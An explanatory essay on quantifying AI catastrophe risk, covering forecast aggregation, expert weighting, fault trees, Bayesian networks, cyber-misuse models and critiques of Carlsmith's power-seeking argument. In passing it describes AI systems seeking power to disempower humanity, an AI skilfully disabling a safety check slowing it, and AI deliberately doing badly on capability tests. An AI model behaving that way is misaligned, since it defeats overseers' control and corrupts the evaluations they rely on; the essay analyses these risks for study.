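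Part of the reason is that a consistent forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone who now says 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of ever saying 1%. The METR finding would have alarmed the sceptics, but the median sceptic gave it only a 1% chance. The worried group disagreed among themselves about what it would mean, and some thought it would make catastrophe less likely because governments would finally act.

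Another question showed how much one side's forecasts depend on each other. It asked whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say by 2030 that their own estimate of the risk had halved. One worried participant, who put the risk at 30%, would lower that to 15% if they did and raise it to about 34% if they didn't. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their forecasts, and one explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". It is reasonable to follow people one trusts, since they may have learned something new, but the forecasts of the researchers and their followers should then not count as separate evidence.

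One reader of the institute's summary sided with the sceptics. Complicated arguments about the future are generally unreliable, the reader argued, and one that can't persuade a group of clever people with excellent forecasting records probably isn't good enough to be an exception. The reader added that AI safety researchers have more at stake personally, because their work matters far more if they are right. The reader's case has some force, but the sceptics earned their records on short-run questions, and their own arguments didn't persuade the other side either.

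Such stalemates are common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars could run an experiment together, but forecasters can't run one on human extinction.

The groups' final medians, 20% and 0.12%, differ by a factor of about 170, so at least one group must be badly wrong. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap exaggerates the division among experts in general. Even so, well-informed people can study the same arguments for weeks and still reach very different estimates.

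### Turning many forecasts into one

An organiser who wants a single number has to choose a rule for combining the forecasts, and the choice matters a great deal when they are this far apart. Suppose five experts put a risk at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%.

The *mean* of the five forecasts is their sum divided by five, or 10.6%. The *median* is the middle forecast, 2%. For the *geometric mean of odds*, one converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability. This gives 2.7%.

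*Logarithmic pooling* generalizes the geometric mean of odds by letting experts have different weights, *w*, that add up to one. The pooled probability is proportional to the product of every *p* raised to the power *w*, and the probability of no event is proportional to the product of every (1 − *p*) raised to the same powers. Both are then scaled so that they add up to 100%. With equal weights, the two methods give the same result for a yes-or-no question. Giving the expert who said 10% twice the weight of each of the others raises the pooled probability to 3.3%.

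| Rule | The five forecasts | If the 40% becomes 80% | If the 0.1% becomes one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.6% | 18.6% | 10.6% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.7% | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| Logarithmic, double weight on the 10% | 3.3% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

The mean is the right choice for someone who thinks that one of the five experts is right and that each is equally likely to be that one. The highest forecasts should then dominate, because a one-in-five chance of a 40% risk alone adds 8 percentage points to the overall risk.

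The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all five experts are trying to measure the same thing and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. If everyone learns the same new fact, updating the five forecasts and then pooling them also gives the same answer as pooling first and updating afterwards, which isn't generally true of the arithmetic mean. However, one absurdly low forecast can drag down the result, and a single 0% makes it zero. Logarithmic pooling has the same strengths and weaknesses, but it also requires a good reason for the weights. The median suits a panel in which extreme answers are probably careless, because it ignores how extreme they are. It does this even when the extreme expert knows something the others don't.

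Averaging the adversarial collaboration's two medians gives 10.1%, while taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. A reader who saw only one of these figures would not know that both groups' medians were far from it.

None of these rules accounts for what each expert knows separately. If five experts start from the same prior probability and then find independent evidence, the correct method is to multiply the prior odds by the strength of each expert's evidence, as with the two doctors. If the five experts above all started at 5%, the combined forecast is 0.2%. If they all started at 1%, it is 59%, because the experts who forecast 10% and 40% must then have found strong evidence of danger. The same five forecasts can therefore imply almost any probability, depending on where the experts started and how much their evidence overlaps.

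*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) proves a general version of this. It compares a person who sees only the forecasts with one who also knows what kind of information produced them. As the number of independent experts grows, the first person has no rule that is guaranteed to come closer to the second person's accuracy than always answering 50%. This is a worst-case result, and in practice combining forecasts often helps, as it did on the XPT's short-run questions.

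Some forecasters adjust for experts knowing different things by *extremising*, which means pushing the pooled forecast away from 50%. Jonathan Baron and colleagues defended this in 2014, partly because people who know only some of the facts cautiously stay too close to 50%. Multiplying the logarithm of the odds by 1.5, for example, would turn 2.7% into about 0.5%. But experts who have all read the same arguments have no separate knowledge to combine. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) confirms that any number of perfectly correlated experts are no more accurate than one. And when a risk is tiny, ignorance may push forecasts up from nearly zero instead of holding them near 50%.

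### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed a method called the *classical model*, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Researchers have used it to assess risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions.

Each expert answers about ten or more "seed" questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives three values, which they judge the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The expert answers the questions of real interest in the same way.

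The organisers then score each expert's calibration as the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. With 20 seed questions, an expert whose four intervals contain 2, 8, 9 and 1 of the true answers scores about 0.83, while one whose intervals contain five each scores about 0.0001. Ten of the 20 answers fell outside the second expert's ranges, so those ranges were much too narrow. The organisers multiply the calibration score by a second score, which is higher for narrower, more informative ranges, and drop experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff. The final forecast is an average of the remaining experts' distributions, weighted by their combined scores. Because calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, one or two experts often get nearly all the weight.

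Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 studies. They set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and checked the forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies on a measure that combines calibration with informativeness. The performance-weighted forecasts were somewhat less well calibrated but about twice as informative. In 2021 Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers among the members of each panel and found that luck could not explain how much better some experts were than others.

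In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen had found weaker support for performance weights. He removed one seed question at a time, set the weights with the others, and found that performance weights beat equal weights in only nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objected that removing a question shifts weight towards experts who did badly on it. In 2015, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe questioned whether seed questions resemble the real ones closely enough to justify unequal weights. The validation studies can't fully resolve this doubt, because they nearly always test the method on more seed questions. Still, the results are good evidence that some experts judge their own uncertainty much better than others, and that a short test can help identify them.

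For AI catastrophes, the test is hard to write. Organisers could ask about benchmark scores, the cost of training a model, or the results of a company's unpublished safety tests. An expert who answers these questions well knows a lot about current AI, but may know little about how governments would respond to an emergency or whether an AI would try to seize power.

The choice of seed questions could also decide the result. Given how the two groups did in the XPT, AI questions would move the pooled forecast towards the AI experts' 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100, while climate technology questions would move it towards the superforecasters' 2%. AI questions are the more natural choice, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between short-run accuracy and long-run estimates of risk, so there is little evidence that either set would identify the better long-run forecasters.

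The classical model is better suited to narrower questions relevant to a catastrophe, such as how many AI-run cyberattacks reach a power company each year or how long engineers take to restore a failed grid. The answers for past years are known, so organisers can write seed questions that closely resemble the ones they want answered.

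## What do explicit risk models add?

Experts can estimate how often hackers reach a power company's network and how long engineers take to restore a failed grid. A *risk model* turns such estimates into the probability of a disaster by setting out the causes and steps that lead to it. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that scenarios and estimates are both necessary, because a scenario shows how separate estimates combine into an overall risk, and the estimates help people weigh that risk against the cost of reducing it.

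### A faulty update reaches the power grid

Suppose a power company uses AI to write updates for the software that controls its grid. Each year there is a 20% chance that one of the updates has a fault serious enough to black out a region. The company tests updates before installing them and can undo a bad one afterwards. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

A *fault tree* starts with the blackout and works backwards to its causes. An "AND" gate multiplies the probabilities of things that must all go wrong, and an "OR" gate gives the chance that at least one of several things happens when any one is enough. A bad update gets installed if the tests miss it (10%) or if an engineer in a hurry skips them (5%), so the chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%. Recovery fails only if the automatic rollback fails (10%) and the operators don't take manual control in time (20%), so the chance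 is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. The yearly chance of a blackout is then 0.2 × 0.145 × 0.02, or 0.058%, about 1 in 1,700.

An *event tree* runs in the other direction. It starts with the faulty update and follows each way things could go.

| What happens to the faulty update | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The tests catch it | Nothing | 85.5% |
| The company installs it and the rollback works | A brief disturbance | 13.05% |
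| The rollback fails and the operators take over | Local power cuts | 1.16% |
| The rollback and the operators both fail | Regional blackout | 0.29% |

Multiplying the last row by the 20% chance of a faulty update gives 0.058% again. According to Jackson and colleagues, the 1975 reactor study by Rasmussen's team was the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree.

Both trees treat the failures as independent, which may be wrong. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the events that point to it. Suppose the same AI system runs both the tests and the rollback, and there is a 10% chance that it misunderstands this type of grid controller. If it does, the tests and the rollback each fail 55% of the time, and if it doesn't, they each fail 5% of the time. Each still fails 10% of the time overall, but they tend to fail together, so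 the yearly chance of a blackout rises to 0.14%, or about 1 in 700.

The operators can also use the network to decide how to respond to new evidence. If the tests miss a bad update, the chance that the AI system misunderstands the controller rises from 10% to 55%, and the chance that the rollback fails rises from 10% to about 33%. The operators would be wise to prepare to take manual control at once.

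The company can use the same network to compare safeguards.

| Change | Yearly chance of a blackout |
|---|---|
| None | 0.14% |
| Nobody may skip the tests | 0.13% |
| Training halves the operators' failure rate | 0.07% |
| A separate, unrelated system runs the rollback | 0.06% |

In the fault tree, forbidding engineers to skip the tests cut the risk by almost a third. In this model, the same rule makes little difference because most of the risk comes from the weakness that the tests and the rollback share.

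### From a hacking test to a yearly loss

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) apply these tools to AI in six steps. They have tried the method mainly on cyberattacks, where the expected yearly loss is the product of the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

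1. Choose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method produced 560 possibilities. The team narrowed these down to nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
2. Break each scenario into parts. The chance of success is a product of steps such as getting into a network and running malicious code there. The team took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. Smaller steps are easier to estimate, but each split risks leaving out a route that attackers could take.
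3. Estimate the risk without AI, using past attacks and data on known hacking groups. A specialist reviews the figures.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do. The team used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, and ranked the tasks by difficulty.
5. Estimate what AI adds. Experts answer questions such as how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain piece of malware if it had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They follow the IDEA protocol, so they give a range as well as a best guess.
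6. Combine the answers. The team fits a probability distribution to each range. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every part of the model from that expert's distributions, and calculates the loss. Repeating this many times, a technique called *Monte Carlo simulation*, shows how uncertain the expected loss is.

The method multiplies four factors, so small changes in them compound. If AI raised each by 50%, the expected loss would be about five times as high.

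In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) ran the nine models for AI as it stood in October 2025. Access to AI raised the expected loss in seven of them, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. Expected losses were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve even the hardest tasks the team had selected. In some scenarios AI raised losses mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others by making attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

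The expected loss was lower with AI than without it in the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. One reason was the assumption that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the drop was partly an artifact of the method, because some estimated ranges were narrower with AI, which cut off the very high values and lowered the mean.

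The assumption that AI mostly slows skilled attackers down soon looked doubtful as well. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. One campaign can't show that losses from espionage rose, but it is hard to reconcile with that assumption.

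Most of the estimates in this exercise came from an AI model. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for a single scenario about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups covered, the human estimates of how much AI would increase losses were far higher than Claude's, sometimes over ten times as high. The results based on the human estimates were also so skewed that the mean was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated values.

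Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. That is the right advice, because replacing the simulated specialists with real ones can change a result tenfold. Their work does show that a small team can build explicit risk models, and that others can then find the specific estimate they disagree with.

### Thresholds and bands

AI companies' safety policies usually require extra precautions once a model reaches a certain capability, often described in words such as "meaningful" help to an attacker. Jackson, Raman and colleagues want to replace these words with a probability. Their proposed Bayesian network would combine safety tests, attack data and expert opinion to calculate the probability that the risk has become intolerable. It could include defenders' countermeasures, which Murray's team left out of its first models.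 A government or company could decide in advance what probability would trigger an audit or delay a release.

Such a network could be very hard to fill in. An event with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024 separate probabilities, one for each combination. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Even with a perfect network, society would still have to decide how much risk is intolerable.

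*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on finding dangers that nobody has listed. Assessors work forwards from an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access, and backwards from harms such as a power grid failure. They also imagine one ability at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harms become possible. The framework covers harm from an AI that fails, such as by crashing the grid by mistake, as well as from one that succeeds at the wrong thing, such as skilfully disabling a safety check that was slowing it down.

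This framework uses broad bands of likelihood, each covering about a factor of ten, instead of exact probabilities. Bands avoid false precision when there is little evidence, but multiplying them soon gives a range so wide that it rules out almost nothing. If the probability of each of four steps could fall anywhere in a tenfold range, their product could fall anywhere in a 10,000-fold range.

| Approach | Best suited to | Result | Main weakness |
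|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Finding how AI adds to losses in a known type of attack | A range of yearly losses | Covers few scenarios |
| Jackson, Raman and colleagues | Checking whether a risk has crossed a threshold | A probability that changes with the evidence | Needs a great many inputs |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Finding overlooked dangers | Bands of likelihood and severity | Too coarse for close decisions |

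The three approaches could work together, with the broad search supplying scenarios for the more detailed models. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probability estimates with firm requirements for preventing unacceptable events. Developers of today's AI can rarely guarantee that they meet such requirements, because they don't fully understand how their systems work. The argument that an AI system is safe therefore depends more on its risk model than it would in those fields, even though there is less evidence to support the model.

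### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built the best-known model of long-run AI risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It concerns AI systems that can make plans, understand their own situation, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. An existential catastrophe here means one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not everyone dies. The original model estimated the chance of one by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

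| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
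| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

Separating the premises lets readers see where they disagree. Someone who thinks safe systems will be easy to build can lower the 40% in the third row and leave the rest unchanged. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examines a closely related set of claims one at a time, which would be impossible if the model gave only a figure of 5%.

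Some critics think a long chain of premises makes the risk look too small. Five steps at 50% each give an overall probability of about 3%, while five at 80% give about 33%, and people are often reluctant to assign a probability as high as 80%. A modeller can also lower the overall probability by adding more steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination.

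The example shows where such reasoning can fail, though one surprising result doesn't prove that 2% was wrong. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than people thought, so the chance of surviving the fifth should be higher than it looked at the start. Likewise, if AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage while seeking power, the people in charge have probably lost a good deal of control. Carlsmith's fifth probability is meant to account for this, but Carlsmith acknowledges that it is hard to imagine fully updating on events that haven't happened.

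Carlsmith also warns that the model gives a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises are false. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new probabilities for the premises.

A chain of probabilities can also overstate the risk. A pessimist could list five things that must all go right for humanity to survive and give each an 80% chance, which would put the risk of disaster at 67%. The arithmetic is as valid as Carlsmith's, but the result depends on whether disaster or survival requires more conditions, and multiplying the probabilities doesn't show which does.

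Others object that the model makes guesses look like measurements. If Carlsmith's first five probabilities were ten percentage points higher and the last were 100%, the total would be 13%. If all six were ten points lower, it would be 1.6%, about an eighth as much. Yet hardly anyone can tell by reflection whether a premise like the third deserves 40% or 50%. Carlsmith also reports trying to make the probabilities consistent with one another and allowing loosely for outside considerations, so the six numbers may partly reflect an overall judgement that Carlsmith had already made.

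Assigning probabilities to premises can also hide a weak argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all find power useful. The case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this claim, since an AI could want extra computers without seeking enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the leading defences of the claim, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, don't establish the strong version. If Thorstad is right, the third and fourth premises need better support. Carlsmith's defenders can reply that a 40% probability already allows for considerable doubt, but readers can't tell from the number alone whether it takes this objection into account.

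### When the average is much higher than the typical result

Carlsmith's model uses one number for each step, although nobody knows the right ones. A health economist tried to include that uncertainty in an entry to a 2022 essay contest on AI risk. The economist asked 42 people interested in the subject for the probability of each step in a similar chain. Their average estimates of the total risk were mostly between 10% and 50%. A computer then repeatedly drew a random answer for each step and multiplied the answers together. Most of the products were below 3%, and the economist's best estimate was 1.6%.

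The products are mostly low because one small number is enough to make a product small. Suppose each of five steps is equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%. The total risk is below 0.1% in half of the 32 possible combinations. The mean is still 3.1%, and more than half of that comes from the combination in which all five steps are at 90%.

The dispute is over which of these figures to call "the risk". The entrant used the geometric mean of odds, which can make sense for combining several people's opinions. But one person who thinks all 32 combinations are equally likely should use the ordinary mean, 3.1%, just as a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report their mean.

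A second problem is that the random draws can combine a pessimist's answer on one step with an optimist's answer on the next, as if the steps were independent. If each run instead sets all five steps in the example to 90% or all five to 10%, the mean rises from 3.1% to 29.5%, even though the experts' estimates for each step haven't changed. Murray's team avoids part of this problem by drawing all the values in each run from the same expert.

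The entry still shows that an average risk of 3% could mean two things: the danger is about 3% whatever we learn, or it is probably negligible but possibly very large. Research that could establish whether the danger is negligible or large is worth much more in the second case.

### What a model leaves out

A model can't include a danger that nobody has thought of. Suppose hackers could also black out the region by tampering with the grid company's updates, with a 0.1% chance each year. The true risk would be about 0.24%, not 0.14%, and estimating the other numbers more carefully wouldn't reveal the difference. Engineers can add a "leak" term to a network to allow for unknown routes, but they have to guess its size. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. Analysts later found missing routes, among other faults, in the 1975 reactor study too.

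Risk models can leave out routes to disaster, so some of the 22 experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues thought that many current models give only a lower bound on the risk. But the result is a lower bound only if the probabilities in the model are not too high. A model that omits half the routes and doubles every probability could overestimate or underestimate the risk.

A model can also miss rare, extreme losses even when it includes the right route. Murray's team asks experts to estimate the average damage from a successful attack and to say how unsure they are of that estimate. An expert thinking of ordinary attacks may hardly consider one that does a thousand times as much damage, even if such attacks account for much of the true average. The team recommends modelling these extreme attacks separately.

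According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models also assume that their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. Murray's team makes each step depend on the one before but doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, even though easy targets attract more criminals. The number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from 10 in a model with five parameters to 45 in one with ten. Estimating all 45 relationships would mean asking experts for even more numbers they don't know, so a simpler model may be more reliable.

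The parts of a model are easier to think about than the whole, but people still have to estimate most of them. In the ransomware study, one specialist apparently overlooked the figure for attacks without AI and gave a value three times lower. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. Using AI for the estimates is cheaper, but then AI systems help judge how dangerous AI systems are, and they may share the same blind spots.

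The test scores that go into the models can also be too low, either because testers don't try hard enough or because an AI deliberately does badly. Every model that relies on those scores will then underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility would matter more than any other parameter.

### Checking a model before the disaster

Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods. No such records exist for AI catastrophes, so researchers can only test parts of a model, or test it on smaller events.

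*Backtesting* means giving a model only the information available at a past date and checking its predictions against what happened next. Jackson, Raman and colleagues suggest trying this with known attacks, such as the Chinese espionage campaign. This is difficult because sources disagree widely about how much damage an attack did and seldom record what AI contributed. As more hackers use AI for everyday work, attacks without AI will also become harder to find for comparison.

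Experiments can test individual steps, as the trial with novices in a biology laboratory did. Publishing a model's prediction before such a trial would stop the modellers from adjusting it afterwards. Murray and colleagues plan to do this, and one of their models already implies a prediction that security firms could check: once AI can solve all of BountyBench's tasks, each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks that both lock and steal the victim's data.

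The team also tested its reviewing process. It secretly replaced three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons for them, with false ones, then asked a cybersecurity expert to check all twelve. The expert objected to all three false ones. This is encouraging, but the test involved one person and one model, and it shows only that the expert could spot planted errors. An honest mistake that most experts share would be much harder to catch.

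Modellers can also change the inputs one at a time to see which ones need better estimates. A rough estimate is enough for an input that hardly affects the result when doubled, but if a plausible change to an input reverses the conclusion, the next experiment should measure that input.

The workshop's participants favoured building several models with different structures and comparing them, as climate scientists do. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence if they use the same experts and data, but disagreement is still useful. In the grid example, the fault tree and the Bayesian network both imply that better training for operators would halve the risk, so the company can start on that now. Their results differ for a separate rollback system, which has no effect on the risk in the fault tree but cuts it by more than half in the network. The company should find out whether its tests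 and its rollback share a weakness before it decides whether to add that system. A regulator with a legal limit of 0.1% a year has a harder problem, because the blackout risk is below the limit in one model and above it in the other.

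## How should experts' probabilities be weighed against a model's result?

A risk model gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what follows if it might be wrong. They start from a standard rule of probability:

total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

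Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the model has a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster would be 1% if it does. The case where the model is sound contributes 0.99 in a million to the reader's estimate, and the case where it is flawed contributes 1% × 1%, or 100 in a million. The total is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

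The same doubts hardly matter if the model's figure is high. If that figure had been 10%, the total would be 9.9%. In general, doubt about a model moves the estimate towards what one would believe without the model, which usually raises a very low estimate and lowers a very high one.

### How often careful arguments fail

Ord and his co-authors looked for evidence on how often scientific arguments have serious flaws. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database. A statistical analysis suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even that estimate is a minimum for the share of papers with serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

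An argument can fail because of its theory, its model or its calculations. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat to estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which was far too low because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones.

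The main case in *Probing the Improbable* is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. One worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State was that it might create "strange matter", which would turn the whole planet into strange matter. A 1999 paper used natural collisions between cosmic rays to put the chance below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the 1999 paper's argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the risk the paper calculated.

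In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. But their corrected calculation put the risk even lower, at under one in a trillion per year. The formula needs a separate figure for the risk if the argument is flawed, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

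The physicists who studied the risk from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva guarded better against error by giving three arguments. First, several theories imply that such tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Second, any that didn't evaporate would be dangerous only if they could quickly lose their electric charge, which is unlikely on current physics. Third, if they could do that too, cosmic rays should already have made black holes that destroyed certain dense stars, which astronomers can still see. Extra arguments help a great deal if their flaws are independent. In the one-in-a-million example, a second argument with its own 1% chance of a flaw would cut the total risk from one in 10,000 to about one in 500,000.

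Ord and colleagues still thought the collider's safety case was incomplete. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance of it killing all 6.5 billion people on Earth had to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if only one such safety argument in 10,000 is flawed, the chance of disaster when the argument is flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no good reason to put it that low. The collider has since run for years without harm, but no one would have survived to report a disaster.

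According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the black hole study's authors mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Even a one in a trillion chance of a mistake in the physics would be vastly larger than that, so the figure is almost useless for estimating the total risk.

### Two numbers that no model supplies

The formula depends on two judgements, the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one. The table shows how much they matter when a model gives a risk of one in a million.

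| Chance that the model is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 100 |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against forecasts of extinction from AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, or the risk of extinction if it is. Forecasters should allow for such errors, but their forecast is then a guess rather than the output of a model.

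Ord and colleagues agree that the risk if there is a flaw is very hard to estimate, but reply that rough figures are enough to show that nobody should take a reported risk of one in a billion at face value. They apply the same reasoning to their own paper. If their argument raises an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million but has a 90% chance of being wrong, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the original.

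I think each side is right about a different use of the formula. It shows that a tiny probability from an untested model is unreliable, but it can't supply a trustworthy replacement. It also doesn't make all small probabilities suspect. Lottery operators can rely on odds of one in many millions because they understand the machine and have watched it run.

Some critics say the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. *Probing the Improbable* answers that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel out. This answer works for pencils but less well for advanced AI, because people have described ways AI could cause a disaster and nobody knows whether they are realistic.

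### An expert's number as data

Someone who wants to know the risk if a model is flawed will often ask experts. One way to use their answer is to treat it as an observation, like a reading from a thermometer. Valsecchi (2008), in *Learning from Experts*, credits this idea to Peter Morris, who compared consulting an expert to performing an experiment. The listener then updates by Bayes' rule:

odds after hearing the expert = odds before × likelihood ratio

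The likelihood ratio is the chance that the expert would give this answer if the disaster is coming, divided by the chance that they would give it if the disaster isn't coming. It depends on what the listener believes about the expert, so the expert can't supply it.

*The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (Lund and Iyer, 2024) gives an example from forensic science. A juror, Alice, hears a fingerprint examiner declare a match. She assumes that the examiner has some skill but knows nothing about his record, and her likelihood ratio is only 4. She then sees test results for prints whose source was known, in which examiners declared a match for 61.4% of pairs from the same finger and 0.147% of pairs from different fingers. Her ratio rises to 358. If she had started at even odds, after the testimony she would put the probability that the prints came from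 the same finger at 80% without the test results and 99.7% with them.

An expert's track record can change how an answer should be interpreted. In one study, firearms examiners answered "inconclusive" for 1% of cartridge cases from the same gun and 33.7% of those from different guns. An "inconclusive" from these examiners was therefore good evidence that the suspect's gun was *not* the source. Lund and Iyer criticise what they call "deferential Bayes", in which listeners adopt the expert's own assessment of the evidence instead of working out how much weight that assessment deserves.

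No test results like these exist for forecasts of AI catastrophe. Suppose a reader puts the risk at 1% and then learns that a panel's median is 5%. The reader should move all the way to 5% only if they think the panel is about five times as likely to give that answer when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't. If they think it is twice as likely, they should move to about 2%. If panels tend to answer 5% either way, which is possible given how often surveys produce that number, the reader should stay at 1%.

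A reader can simply adopt the panel's 5% if they believe that the panel is well calibrated on such questions and already knows everything the reader knows. Both conditions are hard to meet. The opposite case is an expert who only repeats the listener's own opinion, whom Valsecchi calls the "ultimate yes-man". The listener learns nothing from such an expert but may feel more confident afterwards.

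The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review Joe Carlsmith's six-premise argument about power-seeking AI. They put the overall risk by 2070 at 1%, while his original report had put it at 5%. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith says he lowered his estimate only a little, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust their record on such long-run questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people gave lower figures than he did.

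That last reason is sound, because an expected answer should change one's mind less than a surprising one. Suppose someone's estimate is 5%, and they think there is an 80% chance that the superforecasters will give a lower one. If a higher answer would raise their estimate to 9%, a lower answer should reduce it only to 4%, since 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 9% = 5%. But the lower answer must still reduce the estimate, and Carlsmith accepts that he can't count high numbers from superforecasters as support and ignore low ones.

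### Counting the same evidence twice

A second estimate adds little if it rests on the same evidence as the first. A risk model and an expert panel can share almost all their evidence, because experts often supply the model's inputs. Suppose a reader starts at 1% and moves to 5% after hearing from a panel. Someone then builds a model from the same panel's estimates, and it also gives 5%. If the reader treats this as independent confirmation and multiplies the odds by the same factor again, their estimate rises to 22%. If the model only restates the panel's opinions, the estimate should stay at 5%.

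A model built this way can still help, because it may include data the experts hadn't considered, such as the number of past attacks, and it does arithmetic that people do badly in their heads. It can also show that a panel's answers are inconsistent. For example, the superforecasters' median answers to Carlsmith's six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate of 1%.

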